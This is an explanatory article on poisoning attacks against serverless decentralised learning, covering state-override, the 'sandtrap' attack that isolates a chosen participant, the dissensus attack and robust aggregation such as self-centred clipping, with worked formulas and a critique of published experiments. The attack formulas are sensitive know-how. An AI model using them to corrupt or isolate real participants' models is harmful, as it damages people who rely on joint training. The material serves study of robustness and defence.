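# Poisoning attacks on chosen participants in decentralised learning, and how far the most exposed participant limits the network's robustness

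## How does learning without a server work, and what can a dishonest participant do in it?

In decentralised learning, participants such as phones, hospitals or sensors train a machine-learning model by sending updates directly to one another, without a central server to collect them. Each participant keeps its own data to itself but still benefits from everyone else's. Participants have to trust one another because they cannot check how a neighbour produced an update. In a poisoning attack, a dishonest participant abuses that trust by sending harmful updates. The attacker can also harm one chosen participant and leave the others mostly unaffected, which a server would largely prevent. Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, concluded that such a system is only as robust as its least protected user. Whether they are right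 depends on the details of the training round.

### The training round, with and without a server

A model here is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training by gradient descent changes those numbers in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the model's error on some data.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the version with a server its standard form and its name, federated learning. In each round the server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current model. Each of them runs gradient descent on its own data for a while and sends back the result. The server then averages the returned models, counting each in proportion to the number of training examples behind it, and the average becomes the next shared model. (The "decentralized" in the title refers to the data,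 which stay on people's phones. The training itself has a very definite centre.)

Data are called IID (independent and identically distributed) when each participant holds a fair sample of the whole, as if one big dataset had been dealt out at random. Real data are usually non-IID. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives examples: hospitals that specialise in different diseases see different diagnoses, phones in the city and in the country take different pictures, and some devices hold more data than others. This matters for security because honest participants with unusual data send unusual updates, which can look much like poisoned ones.

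Removing the server reduces the communication load on the busiest machine, which exchanges messages only with its neighbours rather than with every participant in the round. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, measured training up to ten times faster than with a server when the network was slow. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, add that a server is a single point of failure, and that some devices, such as sensors with short-range radios, can reach only nearby devices.

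The peer-to-peer round has three steps. Participant i first trains on its own data, starting from its own current model. It then sends the result to its neighbours and receives theirs. Finally it replaces its model with a weighted average of everything it has in hand, its own result included:

x_i ← Σ_j W_ij · x_j

Here x_j is the model that participant j sent, and W_ij is the mixing weight, the share that i gives to j's model. Lian and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much j can affect i. The weight is zero where there is no link, the weights that i assigns (including the one to itself) sum to 1, and two honest neighbours give each other the same weight. Lian and colleagues put the average before the training step and noted that the order does not affect their analysis. Later versions, such as the one in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized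 Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025), put training first. Some recent work, such as *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026), calls this arrangement "decentralized federated learning", though it still has no server.

A common way to set the weights is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which needs only local information. Neighbours tell each other how many neighbours they have, say d_i and d_j, and each gives the other the weight 1/(max(d_i, d_j) + 1). Each participant gives the remaining weight to its own model. A dishonest participant can inflate its weight by reporting too few neighbours, but He and colleagues point out that this can never make participant i give it more than 1/(d_i + 1).

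### Three participants and one number

In a small example, three participants, A, B and C, are connected in a line, so A and C each talk only to B. Each participant's model is a single number. Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, A gives a weight of 2/3 to its own model and 1/3 to B's, B gives 1/3 to each of the three models, and C gives 2/3 to its own and 1/3 to B's. The models start at 0, 3 and 9, and for now the participants only average.

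| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| After one round | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| After two rounds | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| After three rounds | 2.67 | 4 | 5.33 |

The overall mean stays at 4, and every participant's value moves towards it. A receives nothing directly from C, but C's 9 affects A through B, one round after it reaches B.

Suppose each participant also trains on its own data. The values that best fit the data of A, B and C are 0, 3 and 9, and before each exchange every participant moves a tenth of the way from its current number towards its own best value. Local training pulls the three numbers apart and averaging pulls them together. The two effects balance when A is at 3.25, B at 4 and C at 4.75, and the numbers then stay the same from round to round. If each step is a hundredth of the way instead, they settle closer together, at about 3.91, 4 and 4.09. Lian and colleagues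 proved that the local models in real training converge together in much this way, so any one participant's final model can be used as the common result.

During training, though, the participants are expected to hold different models. The model that one participant holds at a given round is its local state. With a server, everyone who trains in a round starts from the same model, so a participant who received a different one would have been cheated. In a peer network, a difference is not evidence of cheating, and B has no correct value against which to check what C sends. An attack on a chosen participant exploits this gap.

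### Who talks to whom

A network's topology is the graph of links between its participants. Four topologies recur in the experiments. In a ring, every participant has two neighbours. In a torus, a square grid whose opposite edges join up, every participant has four. In a complete graph, every participant is linked to every other. A dumbbell is two complete graphs joined by a single link. He and colleagues compare it to continents that each have a dense network and are connected by one undersea cable.

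With nine participants and equal weights, one neighbour's update makes up a third of the average in a ring, a fifth in a torus and a ninth in a complete graph. The complete graph gives each neighbour the least influence, but the number of messages grows with the square of the number of participants. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) notes that existing robust peer-to-peer methods mostly depend on complete or at least dense graphs, so this growth is an obstacle for them. Sparse designs are still used. *FedSharp* (2026) uses a one-way ring in which each node passes its model to a fixed number of successors. Its dishonest nodes are placed at random on the ring, so the number that send models to any particular honest node varies by chance.

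Topology also determines how quickly averaging reduces disagreement among honest participants. The usual measure is the spectral gap γ, which lies between 0 and 1 for a connected network. One round of averaging shrinks the disagreement to at most 1 − γ times its previous size. In a complete graph with equal weights, γ = 1 and the participants agree after one round. The line of three above has γ = 1/3. In the experiments of He and colleagues, γ was 0.131 for a torus and 0.043 for a dumbbell, so halving the disagreement can take about five rounds in the torus and about sixteen in the dumbbell.

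### What a Byzantine participant can do and know

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send any message, whether because it is malicious or because it is broken. The term comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. In a peer network, a Byzantine participant can also send different updates to different neighbours in the same round, known as inconsistent updates. Secure broadcast protocols can guarantee that all participants receive identical copies if every participant can reach every other directly, but He and colleagues point out that these protocols are not available on a sparse graph.

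In the threat model of He and colleagues, the attacker cannot alter the model stored on an honest machine or tamper with a message between two honest neighbours. They also assume that the honest participants would still form one connected network if all the Byzantine ones were removed. Without that assumption, a Byzantine participant could be the only link between two groups of honest ones and cut them off from each other by sending nothing, and no rule for combining updates could prevent this.

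Papers differ more on what the attacker knows. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, assume that Byzantine machines have complete knowledge of the system and can collude freely. He and colleagues assume they know the data and models of every honest participant. Raynal and colleagues give their attacker every message on the network and all the mixing weights, but not the honest participants' training data. These strong assumptions suit a proof of safety, since a defence that survives an all-knowing attacker also survives a weaker one, but they make an attack look more effective than it would be with less knowledge. Raynal and colleagues concede that such an attacker is very unlikely in practice.

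A participant also learns from the protocol itself. Its neighbours send it their updates every round. It knows public settings such as the size of the training steps, and under the Metropolis–Hastings rule it can work out the weight that each neighbour gives it. This may be nearly enough to attack one participant. Raynal and colleagues observe that, under plain averaging, an attacker can take over participant i's model as soon as it sees all the updates that i receives, which it does if it is a neighbour of all i's neighbours. Many protocols let users pick their neighbours freely, so an attacker could connect to the participants it needs. The attack still relies on the strong assumption that the attacker sees the honest updates of a round before it sends its own. In a real network, it would have to arrange to send last.

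### Two meanings of "targeted"

The literature uses "targeted attack" to mean two different things, so readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

In the older and more common sense, the target is a behaviour. The standard example is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a certain trigger, but otherwise leaves it working normally. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that labels cars with a racing stripe as birds. In the paper's experiments, a single attacker taking part in a single round brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight attackers were enough to reach 50%. The attacker in this setting does not choose whom to harm, because the server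 sends the same backdoored model to everyone.

In its other sense, a targeted attack is aimed at a particular participant. Raynal and colleagues use the term for an attack that denies one user the benefits of joint training while the others carry on training. The attacker may not care which errors the victim's model makes. The claim that the least protected user limits the network's robustness concerns attacks of this kind. Backdoors are relevant to that claim mainly because they leave a recognisable mark, so planting one in a participant's model lets researchers track how far the harm spreads.

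### Rules for combining updates

How much a dishonest participant can do depends largely on the last step of the round, where each participant combines what it has received. Plain averaging offers no protection. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the result is a weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, a single Byzantine participant can set it to any value. The attacker subtracts everyone else's weighted contributions from the result it wants, then divides by its own weight. In the line of three, B averages A's 0, its own 3 and whatever C sends, with a weight of one third each. If C wants B to end up at 100, it sends 297.

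Robust aggregation rules limit or discard suspicious updates. To compare the basic ones, suppose a participant holds 3 and receives 2, 4 and 6 from honest neighbours and 100 from a Byzantine one. The average of the honest values, including the participant's own, is 3.75.

- The mean adds everything up and divides by five. It gives 23.
- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, separately for each parameter. It gives 4.
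- The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end gives 4.33.
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, keeps one whole update and throws the others away. With n updates of which at most f are Byzantine, it scores each by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest fellows and keeps the one with the lowest score, here 3.
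- Self-centred clipping, the rule of He and colleagues, keeps every update but shortens those that lie too far from the receiver's own model. With a limit of 2 and equal weights it gives 3.8.

Practitioners tend to prefer MultiKrum, a variant of Krum that averages several of the best-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof of its robustness in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

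Most of these rules were designed for a server that sees many updates at once, and they work poorly on sparse networks. Krum's guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2. A participant in a ring has only three updates, including its own, so the guarantee does not cover even one Byzantine neighbour. Non-IID data can also make these rules fail, even without an attacker. An experiment by He and colleagues trained models to recognise handwritten digits on a dumbbell network, whose two halves are joined by a single link. One half held the digits 0 to 4 and the other held 5 to 9. With the trimmed mean and two other robust rules, accuracy in the first half stuck at about 50%, because the rules treated the one update from the other half as an outlier and discarded it, which removed all information about the other five digits.

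Self-centred clipping is an attempt to avoid this. The formula is

x_i ← Σ_j W_ij · (x_i + clip(x_j − x_i, τ_i)), where clip(z, τ) = min(1, τ/‖z‖) · z

and ‖z‖ is the length of z. The participant looks at the difference between a neighbour's model and its own. If the difference is no longer than the clipping radius τ_i, it stands. If it is longer, the participant shortens it to exactly τ_i and keeps its direction. In the example above the honest 6 and the Byzantine 100 both count as 5. An honest outlier thus keeps some influence, and on the dumbbell this rule did as well as plain averaging. The attacker keeps some influence too, and needs nothing as conspicuous as 100 to use it, since sending 5 would have had exactly the same effect. Choosing the radius is awkward. A large one gives the attacker more room and a small one slows learning, and the value that theory recommends depends on which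 neighbours are Byzantine, which is just what the participant does not know.

### Byzantine weight

An attacker's influence on a participant depends on how much weight that participant gives it. He et al. define the Byzantine weight of an honest participant i, written δ_i, as the sum of the mixing weights that i gives to its Byzantine neighbours.

Suppose one Byzantine participant, M, has two honest neighbours, P and Q. P has four neighbours and Q has two, so under the Metropolis–Hastings rule P gives M a weight of 1/5 and Q gives it 1/3. Their Byzantine weights are therefore δ_P = 0.2 and δ_Q = 0.33, and every honest participant without a link to M has a Byzantine weight of zero. If Q's other neighbour were also Byzantine, with no more than two neighbours of its own, δ_Q would rise to 0.67. None of these figures would change if the network had a thousand more honest members elsewhere, though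 M would then make up only about 0.1% of participants. He et al. call the overall fraction of Byzantine participants irrelevant in a decentralised network because an attacker can send a different message along each link, which makes the weight of the links the relevant measure.

Self-centred clipping limits each difference to at most τ_i, so the Byzantine neighbours together can move participant i by at most δ_i · τ_i in one round. With a radius of 2 for both P and Q, M can push P by up to 0.4 per round and Q by up to 0.67.

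The largest Byzantine weight at any honest participant is δ_max, here 0.33, and theorems about the whole network use this worst case. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) uses a similar measure, the "local contamination rate", which is the largest fraction of poisoned neighbours around any honest participant. An analyst who knows which participants are dishonest can calculate both numbers, but Q can't, because it knows only that it has two neighbours.

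## How can one participant cut a chosen victim off from the rest?

An attacker can isolate a participant by sending it a message that cancels out its neighbours' updates. The victim stays connected and still exchanges updates every round, but the exchange leaves its model unchanged, so it learns only from its own data. Raynal and colleagues named this the sandtrap attack. It is the one-victim form of state-override, in which a Byzantine participant decides what a neighbour's model will be after averaging.

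### Choosing the result of a neighbour's average

Under plain averaging, participant i's new model has an honest part and an attacker's part. With b for the attacker and m for the message it sends to i,

x_i ← Σ_j W_ij · x_j + W_ib · m

where the sum runs over the honest participants, i itself included. If the attacker knows the honest part, it can solve for the message that turns the result into any target T:

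m = (T − Σ_j W_ij · x_j) / W_ib

Blanchard and colleagues used this calculation to show that plain averaging offers no defence. A small mixing weight does not protect the victim, because the attacker can offset it by sending a larger message.

Two neighbours of an attacker usually hear from different participants, so their honest parts differ, and a message that overrides one would only disturb the other. The attacker therefore works out a separate message for each neighbour and sends these inconsistent updates, which lets it overwrite all its neighbours in the same round.

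*On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) first described state-override as a privacy attack. The attacker overwrites the victim's model with parameters that make the victim's next update reveal its training data, then reconstructs images from that update one round later. The paper mentions in passing that the same method could plant a backdoor or wreck a model. Raynal and colleagues took up state-override for these purposes and added the sandtrap.

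### Making the victim average to itself

For the sandtrap, the attacker sets the target to the victim's own update, the model x_v that the victim has just trained and sent out. The message becomes

m = (x_v − Σ_j W_vj · x_j) / W_vb

Because the victim's weights sum to 1, the same message can be written in terms of differences, which makes the mechanism easier to see:

m = x_v − Σ_j (W_vj / W_vb) · (x_j − x_v)

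Each honest neighbour pulls the victim's model towards its own by the neighbour's weight times the difference between the two models. The attacker adds up these pulls and sends a message that pulls equally hard in the opposite direction.

Suppose the victim's model is the single number 2, two honest neighbours hold 4 and 6, and the victim gives a weight of 1/4 to each of the four updates, including its own and the attacker's. The neighbours' models exceed the victim's by 2 and 4, a total of 6, so the attacker sends 2 − 6 = −4 to cancel them. The victim then computes (2 + 4 + 6 − 4)/4 = 2, so its model does not change. It would have moved to 4 if the attacker had sent 4, the average of the three honest models, and to 3.5 if the attacker had sent back the victim's own 2.

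The victim's model still changes, because the victim trains on its own data before every exchange. If training moves the model from 2 to 1.9, the attacker aims for 1.9 in that round. The effect is the same as cutting all the victim's links, except that its connections look normal to it and it keeps sending its increasingly one-sided model to its neighbours.

The attacker also wants the other participants to train undisturbed. Raynal and colleagues propose that it send them an average of the honest updates, leaving out the victim's. The rest of the network should then train as though the victim had left, but in their experiment the other participants were also worse off.

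### What clipping changes

Self-centred clipping limits the size of the corrections an attacker can send. If the victim is at 2 and the clipping radius is 1, the honest neighbours at 4 and 6 each count as only 1 above the victim, so their joint pull is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The attacker's −4 is 6 below the victim but counts as only 1 below. The victim moves to 2.25, compared with 2.5 without the attacker's pull, so the attacker has cancelled half of the honest pull, the most it can in this example.

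If the victim only averaged, with its neighbours fixed at 4 and 6, it would still move slowly towards them and approach 4, compared with 5 if the attacker exerted no pull. But the victim also trains. Suppose that local training takes it halfway back to 2 before every exchange. After each exchange, it then settles at 3 without the attacker's pull and at 2.5 with it, which is half as far from 2, the value it would reach on its own. Clipping limits how far all the neighbours, honest ones included, can move the victim in a round, but it does not limit the victim's own training. An attacker that cancels only part of the honest pull may therefore leave too little of it to outweigh that training.

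Real models have many parameters, which helps the attacker because honest neighbours can pull in different directions. In the example, both pull in the same direction, so their pulls add up in full. Suppose instead that one pulls the first parameter up by 1 and the other pulls the second parameter up by 1. These pulls are at right angles, so their combined length is about 1.41, not 2. The attacker, who can still pull by 1, cancels 71% of the total instead of half. If the two honest pulls are 120 degrees apart, their combined length is 1 and the attacker can cancel everything.

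The same thing happens with more neighbours. If a victim has three honest neighbours, equal weights, and a radius so small that it shortens every update, the attacker can cancel a third of the honest neighbours' combined pull when all three pull in the same direction, and 58% when they pull at right angles to one another. Participants with very different data are likely to pull in different directions, so non-IID data should make a victim easier to isolate. Their pulls will still have something in common, because part of each honest neighbour's difference from the victim comes from the victim having just trained on its own data, and that part is the same for all of them.

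The attacker's message must also point in the right direction. The formula above adds up the full differences, so one distant neighbour can dominate the message's direction, even though the victim will shorten that neighbour's update. If two right-angled pulls have lengths of 1 and 10 before clipping, an attacker using the formula pulls almost entirely against the longer one and cancels only about 36% of the clipped total. Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, adapted state-override so that the attacker first shortens the honest differences, as the victim will, and then cancels the result. This brings the cancelled share back to 71%.

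Everything so far assumes a fixed radius. He and colleagues also derived an ideal radius from the distances to honest neighbours:

τ_i = √( (1/δ_i) · Σ_j W_ij · ‖x_i − x_j‖² )

The sum covers only honest participants, so no real participant can calculate it. In the running example, the ideal radius is √20, about 4.47. The victim then leaves both honest updates at full length, cuts the attacker's pull from 6 to 4.47, and moves to 2.38 instead of 3.5. The attacker has cancelled about three quarters of the honest pull. This is a larger share than with a radius of 1, but the remaining pull is also larger (0.38 compared with 0.25).

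### The 2023 experiment

Raynal and colleagues tested both attacks on nine participants, one of them Byzantine, who trained a small image classifier for 300 rounds on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They divided the images by class, so each of the eight honest participants held roughly one of the ten digits and could not learn the whole task alone. Everyone used self-centred clipping with equal weights, with the ideal radius in one set of runs and a constant radius of 1 in another. The two topologies were a torus and a dumbbell.

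In the state-override runs, the attacker's target was a model whose parameters were all zero. Clipping delayed the attack but did not stop it. On the dumbbell with the ideal radius, the squared distance between the attacker's neighbours and the target fell from 82 to 1 within 30 rounds, and by round 60 every participant was within 0.01 of the target. The slowest combination took at most 150 rounds. Once overwritten, the attacker's neighbours passed the useless model on to their own neighbours, so the attacker did not have to reach everyone directly. The attack spread faster on the torus, where the attacker had four neighbours, than on the dumbbell, where it had two. It was also faster with the ideal radius, partly because the attacker could make that radius grow.

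For the sandtrap, the victim was the first participant on the attacker's list of neighbours. The table shows average accuracy after 300 rounds.

| | Torus, ideal radius | Torus, radius 1 | Dumbbell, ideal radius | Dumbbell, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.9% | 87.0% | 62.6% | 80.8% |
| Sandtrap, victim | 15.4% | 9.2% | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| Sandtrap, all non-victims | 62.1% | 49.4% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
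| Rest of the victim's group (3 participants) | – | – | 35.8% | 24.7% |
| Other group (4 participants) | – | – | 48.8% | 45.2% |
| State-override, all honest participants | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

With a radius of 1, the victim did no better on either topology than a model that gives the same answer for every image, which gets about 10% right. It had apparently learned nothing usable about the other digits from 300 rounds of exchange. With the ideal radius it learned a little, which fits the arithmetic above, where the ideal radius preserved more of the honest participants' pull.

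It is much less clear that the attack spared the other participants. On the torus, their accuracy fell by 22 percentage points with the ideal radius and 38 with the constant one. On the dumbbell, it fell by 19 and 46 points. A 46-point drop is too large for an attack meant to harm one participant and leave the others training normally.

Some of that loss comes from missing the victim's data. Each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST, so if the victim was the only holder of one or two digits, its absence alone would lower the others' accuracy by 10 to 20 points. That could account for nearly all of the loss on the torus with the ideal radius, but only about half of it with a radius of 1.

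On the dumbbell, the victim was one end of the only link between the two groups. Once it stopped passing on what it received, each group could learn only from its own members. Four of the eight honest participants are in the other group and hold about half the digits, while the three left in the victim's group hold three or four. If the groups were separate and learned their own digits perfectly, they would therefore score about 50% and between 30% and 40%. With the ideal radius they scored 48.8% and 35.8%, which the loss of the link explains well. With a radius of 1, the victim's group fell to 24.7%, well below that range. Raynal and colleagues suggest that its members could not filter out all the poor updates that the isolated victim kept sending them. An isolated participant would then be worse for its neighbours than an absent one, because they keep averaging its model into theirs.

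The attacker's message to non-victims may also have lowered their accuracy for a reason unrelated to isolating the victim. Raynal and colleagues describe this message as an average, but the weights in their printed formula add up to less than 1. For example, a non-victim might hold 4, have one other honest neighbour at 6, and give a quarter of its weight each to itself, that neighbour, the victim and the attacker. The average of 4 and 6 is 5, but the formula gives (4 + 6)/4 = 2.5. An attacker that followed the formula exactly would keep pulling its non-victim neighbours towards zero, which amounts to a weak state-override with the all-zero model as its target. It is unclear whether the code in the experiment did this.

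Running the same network with no attack and the victim removed could have separated these causes. Raynal and colleagues refer to such a baseline when they call the non-victims relatively unharmed, but they report no accuracy for it. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of the loss comes unavoidably from losing the victim and how much is a side effect of the attack.

The split by class also makes isolation about as harmful as it can be, because a participant that has seen only one digit depends on the others to learn the rest. If each participant instead held a random eighth of the images, an isolated victim would still have thousands of examples covering all ten digits and would probably train a decent model. The sandtrap would still cut it off, but the victim would lose far less. Real networks lie somewhere between these extremes. Participants with narrow data, such as a hospital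 that treats only a few diseases, have the most to lose from isolation and also the most reason to join.

So the experiment shows that one attacker can ruin a chosen participant's model despite self-centred clipping, at least in a very small network with extreme data, but not that the attacker can do so discreetly.

### What the attacker has to know

As with any state-override, the attacker must know all the updates and weights that enter the victim's average, and must send its own message last. The experiment gave the attacker this knowledge, which it could not have obtained from its links alone because it was not a neighbour of all the victim's neighbours.

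In a torus of nine, a three-by-three grid, two linked participants share only one neighbour, so the attacker was linked to only one of the victim's three honest neighbours. In the dumbbell network, the attacker had only two links, one of them to the victim, so it was linked to at most one of the victim's four honest neighbours. An attacker that saw only what arrived over its own links could not have carried out the attack as described in either network. It would have needed more links, and a participant linked to everyone might attract attention.

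The attacker also needs to find out which participants send updates to the victim. Pasquini and colleagues describe a "neighbors-discovery trick" for an attacker that receives updates from many participants. Under plain averaging, the victim's new update is the average of last round's updates from its neighbourhood plus one small training step. The attacker averages different subsets of the updates it saw last round and picks the subset whose average is closest to the victim's new update. This works only if the attacker has links to all the victim's neighbours, which it needs anyway to cut the victim off. *From Models to Network Topologies*, by Feng, Gao and colleagues, presents another attack that infers which participants are linked in a network without a server.

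The need to send last is easier to get around. If everyone must send at the same moment, the attacker can use the previous round's updates as a guess at the current ones. Pasquini and colleagues tried this with state-override and found that the attacker still controlled at least 98.7% of the victim's model, and close to 100% towards the end of training. Raynal and Troncoso also describe the effect of such guessing as limited.

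That figure measures how well the attacker imposes a model of its own choice, and it comes from a small network with plain averaging in which the victim's only neighbours were the attacker and one honest participant. Isolation may tolerate outdated information somewhat less well. If the honest neighbours in the running example have moved from 4 and 6 to 4.2 and 6.2 since the attacker last looked, its −4 leaves the victim at 2.1. The victim has picked up a quarter of each neighbour's latest step, which is what the attacker wants to prevent. These small shifts could add up over hundreds of rounds, although an attacker that watches the victim's updates can see the drift and correct for it. An outdated guess matters less under clipping, because the victim shortens the message anyway and the attacker only has to get the direction roughly right.

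In principle, the attacker might not need to see the other neighbours' updates. The victim's next update is its last average plus one training step, and the attacker knows what it contributed to that average, so it can subtract its own part to estimate the honest part. In the example, it sees an update of about 2 from the victim, knows that its −4 contributed −1, and concludes that the honest updates contributed about 3. The attack would be less precise, because the estimate is at least a round old and the training step has since changed the victim's model, but it would need only a single link to the victim. The need to know the honest updates may therefore protect the victim less than it first appears to, though an experiment would be needed to show how well a sandtrap built on such estimates works.

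Secure aggregation would hide the updates that the attacker needs, because its cryptographic protocols show a participant only the combined update and not the individual ones. Pasquini and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls two participants can still recover an honest participant's update. The attacker arranges for the combined updates those two receive to differ only by the honest participant's contribution, then subtracts one from the other.

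An attacker that knows very little can still achieve a similar effect with the echo attack, also from Pasquini and colleagues. The attacker takes the victim's update, subtracts an estimate of what other participants contributed to it, and broadcasts the result to its neighbours, including the victim. The victim therefore receives an exaggerated version of its own update and overfits to its own data. In a torus of 36 participants, the gap between the victim's accuracy on its training data and on new data was about ten times as large as for other participants. The purpose was again to extract private data. The echo attack isolates the victim less effectively than the sandtrap, because it outweighs the honest neighbours' updates without cancelling them.

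### Later work

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated the sandtrap. Raynal and Troncoso later used state-override against several robust aggregation rules, but they aimed to overwrite every honest participant's model rather than cut one participant off.

A newer attack has a confusingly similar name but aims to make the whole network perform badly. In *User Isolation Poisoning on Decentralized Federated Learning*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to learn how honest updates relate to one another and to generate malicious updates that closely resemble them but weaken the honest participants' influence on the shared model. With 40 honest participants and five or ten malicious ones, they report a 49.5% reduction in test accuracy. The isolation in the title refers to the honest participants' contributions, which the attack tries to keep out of everyone's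 models. The results don't show one chosen participant faring worse than the rest, so they neither confirm nor undermine the 2023 findings.

The sandtrap experiment also tried only one position for the attacker in each topology, and position can matter a lot. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, placed five attackers among 50 participants in a network with a dense core and a sparse edge. Averaged over honest participants, the attackers' backdoor worked on 17.0% of test images with the trigger when the researchers chose positions at random, and on 60.6% when they chose them by calculating how influence would spread. They also found that earlier studies had no common convention for placing attackers, with some picking positions at random and others fixing them ad hoc.

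Gabrielli and Tolomei did not test the sandtrap, and their measure of success, the average accuracy of all honest participants, would barely show its effect. If an attacker cut one victim's accuracy from 87% to 9% and left everyone else untouched, the average would fall by less than 2 points across the 45 honest participants in their networks, compared with about 10 points if there were only eight.

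## How can an attacker push honest participants apart?

An attacker can apply the sandtrap calculation to all its neighbours at once. He and colleagues described such an attack, which they named dissensus, in the paper that introduced self-centred clipping. It is designed to stop honest participants from agreeing on a model, and at high strength it moves their models further apart in every round.

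### The dissensus attack

To attack an honest participant i, each of its Byzantine neighbours sends

m_i = x_i − (ε_i / δ_i) · Σ_k W_ik · (x_k − x_i)

where the sum runs over i's honest neighbours. That sum is their joint pull, which the minus sign reverses. Dividing by the Byzantine weight δ_i makes up for the small share that i gives to the attackers, so the reversed pull has its full effect after averaging. The number ε_i sets the strength of the attack and can differ from one receiver to the next. Under plain averaging, participant i ends the round at

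x_i + (1 − ε_i) · Σ_k W_ik · (x_k − x_i)

The table uses the same numbers as the sandtrap example: a participant at 2, honest neighbours at 4 and 6, one attacker, and a weight of 1/4 for each update.

| ε | Attacker sends | Participant ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.75 |
| 1 | −4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | −7 | 1.25 |

Below 1, the attack slows the participant's approach to its neighbours. At 1 it stops the approach, and above 1 it drives the participant away from them.

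When the attacker does this to everyone, the separation compounds. Suppose two honest participants start at 0 and 10, and each gives a weight of 1/4 to the other and 1/4 to an attacker. With ε = 0, the gap between them halves every round. With ε = 1.5, it grows by a quarter every round and reaches about 93 after ten rounds. Their average stays at 5 throughout, so monitoring only the average would not reveal the attack.

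A strong attack is easy to notice because its messages must be far from the receiver's model, at a distance equal to the joint pull times ε_i/δ_i. He and colleagues argue that dissensus is harder to detect than Peng and Ling's earlier zero-sum attack, in which the attacker makes the neighbours' updates add up to zero. In the example above, a zero-sum attacker would send −10, which is 12 away from the participant, while a dissensus attacker with ε = 1 would send a value 6 away. Both honest neighbours are still closer than that, at no more than 4 away. Dissensus is hard to notice only when the attack is weak or the honest neighbours already nearly agree with the receiver.

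With self-centred clipping at a radius of 1, all strengths ε above about 0.17 have the same effect in this example.

### The same message, sent to one or to many

At ε = 1, dissensus and the sandtrap are the same calculation. Written in terms of differences, the sandtrap message to a victim v with one Byzantine neighbour b is

m = x_v − (1 / W_vb) · Σ_j W_vj · (x_j − x_v)

Since b is the only Byzantine neighbour, δ_v = W_vb, and this is the dissensus message with ε = 1. He et al. had already proved that when ε = 1, an averaging round has the same effect on the receiver as no communication. A dissensus attacker sends such a message to every honest neighbour, whereas a sandtrap attacker sends it to one victim and tries to help the others train.

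The difference can be small in a network with a bottleneck. If an attacker has links only to the two participants at the ends of a dumbbell's bridge, dissensus with ε = 1 largely cuts the two clusters off from each other, as the sandtrap did in the 2023 experiment. Attackers who can choose their targets may either spread the attack across the network or concentrate it on such a cut, as He and colleagues note.

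### Why a server prevents it

A dissensus attack depends on sending different updates to different participants. If a central server combines the updates, the attacker may still spoil the shared model, but every participant receives the same one. This is why He and colleagues call dissensus a uniquely decentralised attack.

They make a similar claim about complete graphs, where they say plain averaging "recovers the correct consensus" despite the attack. Their proof shows only that the disturbances cancel when summed over all honest participants, because whatever pushes P away from Q pushes Q equally far from P. The attack therefore doesn't change the honest average, but the participants need not agree on it.

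Suppose three honest participants at 0, 3 and 9 and one attacker form a complete graph with equal weights. With ε = 1, the attacker sends −12 to the first, 0 to the second and 24 to the third. Each honest participant averages the four values it has and ends up where it started, so none of them moves to the honest average of 4. If the attacker had to send all three the same message, they would agree after one round, whatever the message was. So a complete graph helps against dissensus only if participants can ensure that they all received the same message, for example with a secure broadcast protocol.

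### Measuring the disagreement

The usual measure of success for such attacks is the consensus distance, the squared distance between a participant's model and the average honest model. Papers usually report its mean over the honest participants. If four honest participants have models at 0, 0, 200 and 200, the average is 100, each model is 100 away from it, and the mean consensus distance is 10,000.

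The measure does not capture harm that all participants share, so a state-override that gives them all the same useless model reduces it to zero. It also dilutes harm to a single victim. If two equal groups are a distance D apart, the mean is D²/4 whatever the size of the network, but if one participant is D away from 99 others who agree, the mean is only about D²/100. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) avoids the first problem by measuring the distance to the honest average as it was before the exchange. The second problem remains because the paper's measure is also an average over all honest participants.

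He and colleagues used the four values above in their first test of dissensus. Each of the two participants in the middle had a Byzantine neighbour, and they varied the Byzantine weight from 0.05 to 0.5 along with the spectral gap γ. The median and the trimmed mean left large errors even when the Byzantine weight was small and the network well connected. With self-centred clipping and its ideal radius, the error grew almost in proportion to δ_max/γ², so a poorly connected network gave the attackers more influence. But the attack was very weak. With ε = 0.05, it would reduce an attacked participant's movement by only 5% under plain averaging. The failures of the median and the trimmed mean are therefore better evidence about those rules than about dissensus. He and colleagues attribute these failures to the way they arranged the starting values.

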